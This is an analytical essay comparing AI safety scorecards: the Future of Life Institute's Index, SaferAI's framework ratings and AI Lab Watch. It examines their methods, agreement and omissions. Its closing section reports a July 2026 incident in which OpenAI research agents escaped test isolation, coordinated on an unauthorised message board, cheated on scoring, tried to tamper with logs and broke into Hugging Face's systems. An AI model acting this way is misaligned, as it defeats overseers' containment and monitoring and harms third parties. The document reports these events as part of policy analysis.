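The institute almost certainly doesn't round domain scores to the nearest letter, because Meta's published total of 1.32 is too high for that. Under that method, Meta's letters could stand for domain scores of at most 1.5, 0.85, 1.85, 0.35, 1.5 and 1.5, which average 1.26. If the institute rounds down, the same letters allow any total from 1.05 to about 1.47.

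The grading method matters because people mostly repeat the letter grades. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, but its score fell only from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's winter edition to 2.28 in the summer edition, just below the 2.3 boundary. (One passage in the summer edition still gives it a C+.) Axios correctly reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, but OpenAI scored 0.27 higher than Google DeepMind, a gap nine times as large as the drop that lowered OpenAI's grade. An F covers any score from 0 to just under 0.7, so the letters make xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral look more alike than they are.

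Anthropic scored 0.04 below a B-. If three reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given Anthropic a full letter more, its domain score would have risen by 0.33 and its total by 0.33 / 6 = 0.056, enough for a B-. The institute's finding that no company scored above a C+ could therefore have depended on one reviewer's grade in one domain. Anthropic's lead over Meta, at 1.34, is too large to have depended on a single grade.

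### Credit for a survey and a signature

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern the Future of Life Institute's own projects. One is whether a company completed the Index survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that such AI will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it.

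The Future of Life Institute organised the statement, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute described it to reviewers as an open letter with broad support but did not mention its own role in the material it gave them. At least one reviewer, Russell, knew the letter well, since the institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lists him among the notable signatories.

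#### The survey

The institute explains why most of its indicators matter, but gives no specific reason for this one. The closest it comes is in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, a press release for the winter edition, where Cumming (2025) called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency".

A better argument for giving companies credit for taking part is that it partly offsets the risk of answering candidly. OpenAI's admission that it had no written rule about notifying outsiders may have lowered its grade, whereas the entries for xAI and Mistral on the same point record only that staff found no information. The institute also publishes the answers, so anyone can use them.

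However, the answers already count as evidence under other indicators, so a company that replies can benefit twice. A company that published the same information on its own website would not get the credit for replying, although the public would know just as much.

#### The statement

The institute says that endorsing the statement publicly commits people and organisations to restraint and puts global safety ahead of competition, especially when a company's leaders sign. One objection is that this measures agreement with a policy, since someone could run a careful company while believing that governments couldn't enforce a ban or that it would give less careful developers the lead. People who think nobody can yet control a superintelligence will reply that being willing to hold back is the most important safety practice. Even if they are right, a signature is weak evidence of that willingness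 because it doesn't oblige a company to do anything.

The results give some support to the sceptics. Z.ai is the only one of the nine companies whose chief executive signed, and it got failing grades in risk assessment, governance and existential safety. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI also signed, but none of those companies' leaders did.

#### How much the two could matter

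If every reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, going from an F to an A on one of them would add 4.0 / 10 = 0.4 to the domain score and 0.4 / 6 = 0.067 to the total. That is too little to change the order of the top four companies, but it could change some letter grades. Full credit for completing the survey would have taken xAI from 0.65 to 0.72, raising its grade from an F to a D-. If Anthropic's leaders had signed the statement, its total might have risen from 2.66 to 2.73, giving it the only B- in the Index.

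The reviewers may have given these indicators far less weight than this, or ignored them. Nobody publishes the weights, so readers can't find out. The institute could remove the suspicion by listing both facts without asking anyone to grade them.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI's researchers publish their weights, so readers can check them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades the twelve companies that had published a framework, as they promised to do at the Seoul summit. None of the twelve is Chinese, and they include Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which are not in the Index. Six other companies that made the promise, including Mistral, had published no framework for SaferAI to grade.

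The criteria, which SaferAI adapted from older high-risk industries, fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company classifies known dangers, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurable thresholds it sets.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards it will use and how it will check that they work.
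- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who checks them and what the company tells the public.

The second dimension is the most demanding, because it requires a company to state its *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk it will accept. This might be an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks or a number of deaths for biological weapons. The company then has to pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard of protection. For example, it could promise that if a model reaches a certain score on a virology test, its filters will block a certain share of dangerous requests. If the company can't meet that standard, it should pause. Every company scored below 25% for defining its tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

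On each criterion, a company can score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. The scores are closer together at the ends because the researchers wanted to separate companies that ignore a subject from those that at least mention it. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a loose one ("we may consider").

Two researchers did the initial scoring, one for governance and the other for the remaining dimensions. Two more then checked that they had treated all the companies alike. The team wrote more than 100,000 words, or about 130 per score, to explain the 780 scores (65 criteria for each of twelve companies) and suggest improvements. Unlike with a grade in the Index, a company that disagrees with a score can see which passage the researchers quoted and why they judged it inadequate.

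### One criterion, from text to score

To score well on criterion 1.2, a company has to commit to a process for finding dangers that nobody has listed yet. For example, it could let a red team explore a model without a fixed list of things to look for.

All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% for discovering new kinds of risk. On SaferAI's scale, 0% means that a company doesn't mention the subject, and 10% means that it barely acknowledges it. To get 25%, a company has to show some evidence that it has started to think about how it would do the work. Stelling and colleagues found that no framework explicitly states an intention to discover new kinds of risk. NVIDIA writes that it may test for "emerging risks", and Amazon and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, indicate that red teaming might reveal new ones.

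A company could improve on this with a few sentences. It might promise that before every major release, a team will spend a month looking for dangers outside the usual categories and report its findings to the people who decide which risks to monitor. Because this would be a firm promise with a specific process, it should score well above 10% as soon as the company published it, even though the team had not yet started looking.

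A company can also get no credit for a practice it has described, if the description appears only in a research paper. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, and Stelling and colleagues use this case to explain why they count only frameworks. They could not tell whether the paper described a lasting practice or an experiment that Anthropic had since dropped. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents, which could favour large companies that publish a lot.

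### The scores and the "peer ceiling"

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
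| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

Anthropic's total score matches the average of its four scores, (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, which the paper rounds to 34%.

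The marks are low partly because SaferAI chose an aspirational standard. Stelling and colleagues say low scores may also be natural because companies have been writing these frameworks for only a few years, while aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods.

The "peer ceiling" helps answer the complaint that the standard is unrealistic. The researchers calculated it by taking the highest score any company got on each criterion and combining those scores using the usual weights. A company that copied the best passage on every subject would get 51%, almost three times the median. In governance it would get 75%, against a median of 20%. Companies can improve their governance by borrowing arrangements that other industries already use, such as an internal audit team. The ceiling in risk analysis is only 28%, and the researchers suggest that companies may still have to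 develop the methods they need.

The ceiling shows that each of these commitments has been written down by at least one company, but it doesn't show whether a single company could carry them all out together, or whether the companies that wrote them are following them now.

SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. Its advice may have made the framework better, but G42 could also have learned what SaferAI likes to see. G42's score is therefore weaker evidence than the other companies' scores.

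The scores are also getting old. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain, reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### Grading promises

SaferAI grades what companies promise in a document, which is its main limitation. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the report that would normally contain them. A company with careful staff and a short framework can therefore score lower than a careless one with a long framework.

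Under this method, companies also earn marks for having a process, whether or not it is any good. A company can earn marks for setting a clear danger threshold even if the threshold is too high for a dangerous model to reach. It can also earn marks for promising an outside audit, then hire an auditor who lacks the expertise or independence to find problems. To detect these weaknesses, SaferAI would need companies' internal documents and data on how well their safeguards work.

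The researchers defend grading companies' published frameworks by arguing that companies ought to make these particular commitments in public. On this view, a low score is informative even if the company behaves well in private, because regulators and customers can hold it only to what it has published. This defence is fair as long as nobody mistakes a framework's grade for a grade of the company.

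California's SB 53 may bring companies' practices closer to their promises. A large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation. If the fines work, SaferAI's scores should become a better guide to what companies do. But SaferAI gives higher marks for firm, detailed promises, which are also the easiest to prove broken, so a company that worries more about the fine than about its score has a reason to make its promises vaguer.

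## Do the scorecards agree, and what does a score mean?

By mid-July 2025, readers could compare three ratings of the same five companies. AI Lab Watch was up to date as of 13 July, and SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both released new ratings on 17 July.

| Company | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% (1st) | 35% (1st) | 2.64 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 17% (3rd) | 33% (2nd) | 2.10 (2nd) |
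| Google DeepMind | 21% (2nd) | 20% (4th) | 1.76 (3rd) |
| Meta | 5% (4th) | 22% (3rd) | 1.06 (5th) |
| xAI | 3% (5th) | 18% (5th) | 1.23 (4th) |

The SaferAI scores used here are those TIME magazine reported on 17 July. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gives the same scores for Anthropic and Meta. SaferAI keeps revising its ratings, so other versions exist. The Future of Life Institute used the scores of 24 June, which were one to four points higher. The scores in the paper by Stelling and colleagues are up to two points lower. All three versions rank the five companies in the same order.

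### How closely the rankings match

Kendall's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. For every pair of companies, you check whether both rankings put the same one ahead. You then subtract the number of disagreements from the number of agreements and divide by the number of pairs. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the other reversed.

Five companies make 10 pairs. AI Lab Watch and SaferAI disagree on two of them, because DeepMind is ahead of both OpenAI and Meta on AI Lab Watch and behind both in SaferAI's ratings. They agree on the other eight:

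(8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

The Index ranks two pairs of companies in a different order from each of the other scorecards, so those comparisons also give 0.6. Its order for Meta and xAI differs from both. Its order also differs from AI Lab Watch's for DeepMind and OpenAI, and from SaferAI's for DeepMind and Meta.

With only five companies, 0.6 is weak evidence of agreement. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 match any given order at least this well, so two random rankings would agree this closely about 12% of the time. Much of the agreement also comes from Anthropic's first place. Without Anthropic, six pairs of companies remain, each comparison still has two disagreements, and the coefficient drops to (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33.

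On the other hand, a rank correlation treats a narrow gap like a wide one. SaferAI put Meta two points ahead of DeepMind in July and one point ahead in the later paper. If the two companies had swapped places, the coefficient for SaferAI and AI Lab Watch would have been 0.8. The disagreement about DeepMind and OpenAI is harder to dismiss, since DeepMind led OpenAI by four points on AI Lab Watch and trailed it by 13 in SaferAI's ratings.

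### Why Google DeepMind's place changes

*Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) announced the new Index for the institute. On AI Lab Watch, however, DeepMind was ahead of OpenAI that week.

DeepMind came second there, 3.6 points ahead of OpenAI before rounding. It had published and supported more safety research, which added 0.14 × (56 − 37) = 2.7 points to its lead. Stein-Perlman also gave it some credit for planning and gave OpenAI none, which added another 1.6. OpenAI made up some of this, mostly by sharing more information about risks.

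SaferAI grades only what a company has written in its safety framework, so it gives no credit for research itself. Its founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google scored comparatively low despite doing some good safety research because its policies contain few solid commitments. The scores SaferAI supplied for the Index show where those commitments were missing. OpenAI led DeepMind by 12 points in June, and 5.5 of those points came from risk governance. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), OpenAI has 75% for involving external auditors, compared with DeepMind's 10%, and 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk decisions, compared with DeepMind's 0%.

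Meta's lead over DeepMind depended mostly on risk modelling, or working out how a danger could lead to actual harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) gives Meta 69% for this and DeepMind 25%. Risk modelling makes up 40% of a dimension that is a quarter of the total, so the difference was worth 0.4 × 0.25 × 44 = 4.4 points. Meta's entire lead in June was four points. The institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) also gives Meta 90% and DeepMind 10% for promising to pause development when they can't achieve the required protections.

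Those marks show what Meta had written down but give little evidence of what it had done. The institute's staff found minimal detail and no quantitative results in Meta's published tests of its Llama 4 model for biological and cyber risks. They found quantitative results in both areas for DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a high level of detail on the cyber tests. The Index's reviewers gave DeepMind 1.8 for risk assessment and Meta 1.0.

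The Index covers both research and written commitments, and its domain scores nearly reproduce the other two rankings. In existential safety, the order was Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, the same as on AI Lab Watch. In safety frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI led while the other three tied at 1.5, which is compatible with SaferAI's order. DeepMind finished third overall because it beat OpenAI only in existential safety. The two tied on information sharing, and OpenAI scored higher in the other four domains.

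A DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the SaferAI and Future of Life Institute reports didn't consider all of the company's safety efforts or all industry benchmarks. This is true of SaferAI's ratings, and SaferAI would presumably agree, since it set out to grade frameworks. It is a weaker objection to the Index, whose reviewers saw DeepMind's research and praised its safety documentation as well thought out, but didn't think it gave a solid basis for calling the risks acceptably low.

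The three could all be right about DeepMind, because a company can publish excellent research and still promise very little. How many points it should lose for promising little depends on whether you think its researchers' work will influence release decisions even if its policy doesn't require that.

The Index takes companies' public positions and lobbying into account, while the other two scorecards leave lobbying out of their totals. xAI got an F for risk assessment but finished ahead of Meta on the Index because it scored 2.3 against 1.0 for information sharing and 1.85 against 0.85 for governance. Reviewers credited xAI with publishing the standing instructions it gives its models and completing the institute's survey, and acknowledged Elon Musk's public support for California's SB 1047. They marked Meta down because its leaders played down extreme risks and it had lobbied against safety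 laws.

The panel ranked xAI above Meta, but that order later reversed. The reviewers had finished too early to consider xAI's release of Grok 4. By the winter edition, xAI's lead had shrunk to 0.07, according to the Future of Life Institute, and by summer 2026 Meta was 0.67 ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind kept the same order in all three editions.

### Are three first places three confirmations?

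The Future of Life Institute said in its newsletter that SaferAI's ratings were similar to the findings of its own Index. Some similarity was to be expected, because the Index takes its entire safety frameworks domain from SaferAI. The Index's reviewers received SaferAI's score on every criterion and the supporting quotations, and turned these into letter grades.

The reviewers did use their own judgement. One gave extra weight to risk treatment and risk governance, reasoning that understanding risk well doesn't matter much if nobody has the power to act on it. If only those two dimensions counted, SaferAI's June scores would be 44% for Anthropic, 37% for OpenAI, 20.5% for xAI, 19.5% for DeepMind and 17% for Meta, and Meta would fall from third to last of the five. But if SaferAI had misread a framework, the reviewers would still probably have repeated the mistake.

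The Index also uses AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. Stein-Perlman had counted 32 relevant publications from Anthropic, 28 from DeepMind, 12 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta, and the institute's staff added a count of zero for xAI. Critics had already told him he was too strict about which Meta papers qualified. If they were right, Meta lost credit on both scorecards because of his decision.

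The Index's ranking does not depend on this borrowing. The other two projects supplied much of the material for two of its six domains, safety frameworks and existential safety. Without those two, the companies stay in the same order, with averages of 3.18 for Anthropic, 2.48 for OpenAI, 2.08 for DeepMind, 1.41 for xAI and 1.13 for Meta.

A more serious problem is that all three scorecards rely mostly on what companies disclose. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims itself and has to assume official reports are truthful. Suppose DeepMind had added a sentence to its framework saying that outside auditors examine every major model, and SaferAI had raised its mark for external auditors from 10% to 75%. This criterion is half of the audit section, which is a fifth of governance, which is a quarter of the total. DeepMind would have gained 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 65 = 1.6 points, nearly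 enough to catch Meta in July. The Index's reviewers would have seen the higher mark too, and Stein-Perlman might also have given DeepMind credit. If the audits never happened, all three scorecards could have overrated DeepMind.

Even the choice of criteria is not fully independent. Stelling and colleagues say that many of their criteria include practices that experts supported in GovAI's 2023 survey. Doing well on these criteria therefore partly means following practices the survey had already recommended.

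Anthropic's three first-place rankings show that its lead doesn't depend on one author's weights or one way of judging companies. They are much weaker evidence that the public record describes Anthropic's conduct accurately, because nobody involved could check that record independently.

### Coming first and being safe enough

When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024, one reader hoped people would use it to compare companies and not take a high score as proof that a company was responsible. The reader pointed out that the top-ranked company could still pose an unacceptable risk, or even cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks no responsible company would try to build AGI under present conditions could still find it useful to know which of the companies trying is the most careful.

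A score can be read in relative terms, to see which developers did better, or in absolute terms, to see whether any of them did well enough. A ranking supports only the relative reading, however many scorecards agree on it.

A company can also keep its rank while its score falls. Anthropic was still first in SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, but its score had dropped since October 2024. TIME reports that this was partly because Anthropic changed its safety policy days before it released its Claude 4 models. It had committed to deal with insider threats by the time it released models that capable, and it dropped that commitment, which Campos called "very bad process". Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME's request for comment. DeepMind's score also fell, and OpenAI passed it to take second place. SaferAI said that its more detailed method explained some of the changes in scores, so a lower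 score doesn't always mean worse conduct.

The rankings could stay the same even if every company got worse. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk of their own models relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time. If every company relaxed its safeguards because a rival had, Anthropic might well still rank first.

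### What would 100% mean?

A score means something different on each scorecard. A reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's announcement of his 2025 scorecard asked what a score of 37% or 100% would mean, and three months after the announcement nobody in the comments had answered.

On AI Lab Watch, 100% would mean full marks on every criterion that Stein-Perlman lists. He says that the criteria are not exhaustive and that some important things are hard to measure, so a company with 100% would not necessarily be safe. He doesn't name a score that would be good enough. Scores in the middle are harder to interpret, because two companies can get almost the same total by doing well in completely different categories. A company with full marks for risk assessment, safety research and information sharing, and nothing else, would get 27 + 14 + 8 = 49%. A company with full marks in only the other four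 categories would get 51%.

SaferAI grades only written commitments, so a perfect score would mean that a company had promised everything in SaferAI's 65 criteria. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) too generously describes 100% as measures implemented in an exemplary way.

To get full marks, a company would have to state in numbers how much risk it accepts, explain any important departure from the norms of other industries, and show why its safeguards keep the risk below the stated level. Outsiders could then decide whether that level was acceptable. They can't learn the accepted risk from a score of 50%, which also doesn't mean that the company has removed half the risk. For comparing a company with its peers, 100% is a less useful benchmark than SaferAI's "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing commitments. Anthropic's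 34% in the paper is about two-thirds of that ceiling.

Scores on single criteria can change much more than the totals. In June 2025 xAI scored 71% for defining its risk tolerance, but in the later paper every company scored below 25% on this criterion. xAI's total fell only from 19% to 16%. Either xAI's text had changed or SaferAI had begun to judge it differently.

The Index comes closest to an absolute standard, because the institute defines what each grade means in each domain. In the summer 2025 edition, an A for safety frameworks meant that a framework "virtually guarantees prevention of catastrophic risks", a B that it prevents them with high confidence, and a C with moderate confidence. For existential safety, an A required strong quantitative guarantees against catastrophe from superintelligent AI, while a D meant that a company's strategy may prevent one. Taken literally, Anthropic's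 C for safety frameworks meant moderate confidence that its framework prevents catastrophic risks, and its D for existential safety meant that its strategy might prevent a catastrophe from superintelligent AI.

Those definitions are demanding, but reviewers cannot measure most of what they describe. For example, nobody has a tested method for distinguishing a framework that prevents catastrophes with moderate confidence from one that does so with low confidence. The grades are therefore experts' estimates, even though they are worded like findings.

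The overall grade has no definition of this kind because it averages six domains that measure different things. A company with an A in five domains and an F in existential safety would score (5 × 4.0 + 0) / 6 = 3.33, a B+. That would easily be the best result in the Index's history, even though the F would mean that the company's strategy was unlikely to prevent a catastrophe or would make one more likely.

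## What do the surveys and checklists leave out or rank too low?

At the end of their 2023 questionnaire, Schuett and colleagues asked which practices were missing from their 50 statements, and respondents suggested 50 more. Two people suggested an internal review board, and two suggested a merge-and-assist clause, which is a promise to stop competing with another project and help it if it is close to building AGI safely. Each of the other 48 suggestions came from only one person, and nobody else had a chance to rate them, so they are weak evidence of what the whole group would have added.

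*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* paraphrases the suggestions to protect the respondents' anonymity. The list contains slightly fewer new suggestions than entries, because two entries are both about realistic models of catastrophic risk and a few repeat statements from the survey. The table groups some of the others and shows whether the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 Index and AI Lab Watch (2025) cover the same subjects.

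| Subject | What respondents proposed | Index | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking up | Protect whistleblowers; encourage internal criticism | Three indicators | Credit in the 2024 version |
| Plans for AGI | Write down what the company would do with an AGI | One indicator | Planning category |
| Automated AI research | Track and report how well models can do it | Reviewers look for tests of it | Sets the timing for extreme security |
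| Profit and public benefit | Adopt a structure and a board that can put society first | One indicator | Credit in the 2024 version |
| Public participation | Ask the public how much risk is acceptable | No separate indicator | No category |
| Turning back | Keep a way to switch from AGI to narrower products | No separate indicator | No category |
| Moral status of AI | Limit harms that could arise if AI systems are sentient | No separate indicator | No category |
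| Labour and environment | Disclose labour practices and environmental costs | No separate indicator | No category |

Of the practices that survey respondents suggested, whistleblower protection has made the most progress. One respondent asked for it in 2023, and three of the Index's four governance indicators now concern it, covering whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and what has happened to staff who spoke up. Another respondent wanted labs to "track and report on their models' capability to automate AI research and development". In 2026 an Index reviewer criticised xAI for having no data on this. The scorecards may well have come to include these subjects independently of the survey.

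Public participation has been less popular in the surveys and checklists. SaferAI wants each company to put a number on the risk it accepts. People outside the company would bear most of that risk, which raises the question of who should choose the number. Two of the 2023 suggestions would give the public a say, for example through citizens' assemblies.

The suggestion about moral status concerns "AI systems being sentient or deserving moral patienthood", meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake. Nearly everything else on either list is about harm to people. Scoring a company's efforts here would be hard because scientists have no agreed test for sentience, but a scorecard could at least record whether the company has a policy.

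### What outsiders can't see

The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks their models pose, but a company could test thoroughly whether its model can hack a bank and still keep the model on a poorly secured server.

Stein-Perlman scored companies on preparing to protect their weights, but he had to rely on what they disclosed. A company with excellent but secret defences and a company with none could both have scored close to 0%. The institute admits that, more generally, it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

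Surveys avoid this difficulty because respondents can say what a company should do without checking whether it does. In the 2023 survey, six of the 50 statements were about information security, and their average ratings ranged from 1.40 to 1.74. The experts gave the subject considerable support, and the Index mostly leaves it out for lack of evidence, not because of a disagreement about what matters. The omission still affects companies' incentives, because a company can improve its grade by publishing the standing instructions it gives its models but not by making its server room more secure.

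Safety culture is even harder to assess, and the institute says that its focus on documents may undervalue it. The closest indicator is whether employees feel able to report safety concerns, which reviewers judge from leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past incidents. A company with no reported incidents might have a healthy culture, or its staff might be too frightened to talk. The 2026 reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the lack of reports at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation.

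A reader of AI Lab Watch suggested in 2024 that companies survey their staff anonymously about safety and publish the results. Outsiders could then compare companies and watch for changes, although they would need some say over the questions to stop companies from asking only flattering ones.

Some harms to the public are also missing because they are hard to measure. The institute names the erosion of people's ability to think for themselves, effects on education, concentration of power and environmental harm. It calls benchmark results a lower bound and says the Index probably understates the harm AI does.

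### What the authors weren't looking for

None of the survey's 50 statements or the respondents' 50 suggestions mentions lobbying. Schuett and colleagues had defined the practices they were studying as internal policies, processes and structures, which excludes what a company tells legislators. Companies did have legislation to lobby about at the time, because European negotiators were still arguing over whether the AI Act should cover general-purpose models.

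The Index does have an indicator for companies' part in shaping safety laws, and its reviewers complained that the legislative positions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their leaders' reassuring public statements. One objection to scoring this is that a careful company can sincerely think a bill is badly written, and deducting points for saying so measures agreement with the scorers' politics. The reviewers' complaint partly avoids this objection, because readers can notice when a company publicly says it wants regulation but lobbies against every bill, whatever they think of the bills.

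The Index did not cover military use until 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military applications, and the institute reports that all four gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Readers would have learned much less about these companies from a criterion on military use while the bans were in force.

Adding the new indicator didn't ensure that reviewers treated companies evenly. They explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, which they criticised over "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school. Anthropic had forfeited a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system in one such strike, but that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.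 According to the institute, xAI is committed to military use "without ideological constraints", but the reviewers didn't weigh that in their published comments on xAI's grade.

In 2026 the Index also added a record of serious incidents and how companies responded to them. Of the 51 survey respondents, 49 had wanted labs to report accidents and near misses, and earlier editions of the Index already included questions about reporting. But a company that reports every accident promptly can still have many accidents, and the new indicator lets reviewers take that into account.

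### What a list can't tell a company

Some omissions come from the format. A company that can introduce only ten new practices this year can't use an unranked list of fifty to choose them. The survey also left out costs and timing. Stein-Perlman's 2024 recommendations handle timing better because they tie several practices, such as outside audits, to how much AI speeds up research. Such deadlines still make sense if progress is faster or slower than he expected, but someone has to measure that speedup.

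The lists rarely include guidance for when two items conflict. The 2023 respondents wanted labs to coordinate on audits and incident reporting, but workshop participants warned that cooperation between competitors could raise antitrust problems. One respondent suggested saving logs of interactions with AI systems, but participants listed as an open question how to monitor use while respecting people's privacy.

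Most of the survey statements make no exception for conflicts with other concerns, but a few do. For example, one statement is that labs should publish the results of their risk assessments unless doing so would unduly reveal proprietary information or create a significant risk.

The most dangerous conflict is between testing a model well and containing it. Finding out everything a model can do can mean removing its safeguards as well as giving it tools, and the Index's reviewers credited the leading companies with testing versions of their models that don't refuse requests. But a capable model without safeguards is the most likely to cause harm if it escapes the test. A company that tested this way before it could contain the model would improve its score while increasing the danger. A sensible rule would be to strengthen containment before testing. But the survey asked about the two practices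 separately, and scorecards that add up points can't easily include a rule about order.

### Should a company build such systems at all?

If people who oppose building AGI are right, a company could follow almost every standard described so far and still be wrong to build it.

Most of the standards leave out whether companies should be building frontier AI at all. The GovAI survey, SaferAI's ratings, STREAM and AI Lab Watch all cover only how companies do it. Bowman's checklist even starts with keeping up with the leading models.

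Other sources touch on whether developers should be doing this work at all. Survey respondents supported pausing when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and 41 of 51 agreed that labs should increase the computing power of their largest training runs only gradually. These practices would interrupt or slow the work without challenging its purpose. Yudkowsky came closer to challenging it when he wrote that no AGI project was worth joining, and the AI Futures Project puts stopping the race first. The Index covers whether a company has endorsed the call for a ban on superintelligence. Some of its reviewers also described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems.

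There are good reasons to leave the question of whether to build AGI at all out of a standard. The companies have already decided to build it, and a checklist that starts by telling them to close is of little further use to them. If all nine companies in the Index failed such an item, it wouldn't help readers compare them. It might also put off readers who support AGI development but want it to be safer. Many people also think that governments should decide whether to ban a technology, because one company's withdrawal mostly helps its rivals.

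When an assessment leaves out the decision to build frontier AI, readers may take the omission as permission, especially if they mistake a high rank for proof that a company is safe enough. Companies make that decision again each time they raise money or start a larger training run, so it is reasonable to include it in an assessment of their conduct.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each statement was conditional on well-resourced competitors in several countries stopping at the same time. The companies didn't say what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Watchdogs could add these questions to their scorecards without taking a position on whether anyone should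 build AGI.

One of the 2023 suggestions is that labs "maintain a viable way to divert from building AGI", for instance by making narrower models, in case they can't build AGI safely. A company whose business depends on ever more capable general models would find it very hard to stop, whatever it had promised in its safety framework. An outsider could test for this by asking how much of its revenue the company would keep if it never trained a larger model. Someone who thinks AGI will probably be safe can accept such a fallback as insurance, which makes it a better candidate for a shared standard than a demand to stop now.

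### A test of priorities in July 2026

During tests of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release.

OpenAI ran many copies of the model as agents, which could each take actions on a computer by themselves. During training in May and June, the agents were supposed to do many of the exercises without internet access or contact with each other, but they found ways to get both. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents then worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to cheat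 on the test, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

For METR's outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Greenblatt writes in his summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, though each was supposed to be isolated. The agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs.

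Of the five practices that experts rated highest in 2023, four concern deployment: risk assessments, outside audits and external red teams before a model's release, and safety restrictions after it. OpenAI had no plans to deploy this model, so a company could have followed all four fully and still had the same accident. The fifth is testing for dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI was doing when the accident happened.

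Model containment, which ranked 33rd of 50, is the practice that best fits the incident. The statement was that labs should contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, for instance by keeping them on computers cut off from other networks. Besides delays to some training runs, OpenAI's response to the incident includes better-isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and much more monitoring of its models' reasoning.

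The statement about treating internal deployment like external deployment ranked 45th. It fits this case less exactly, because OpenAI was training and testing these agents rather than using them for work. But the reason for the statement, that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it, applies to training and testing too.

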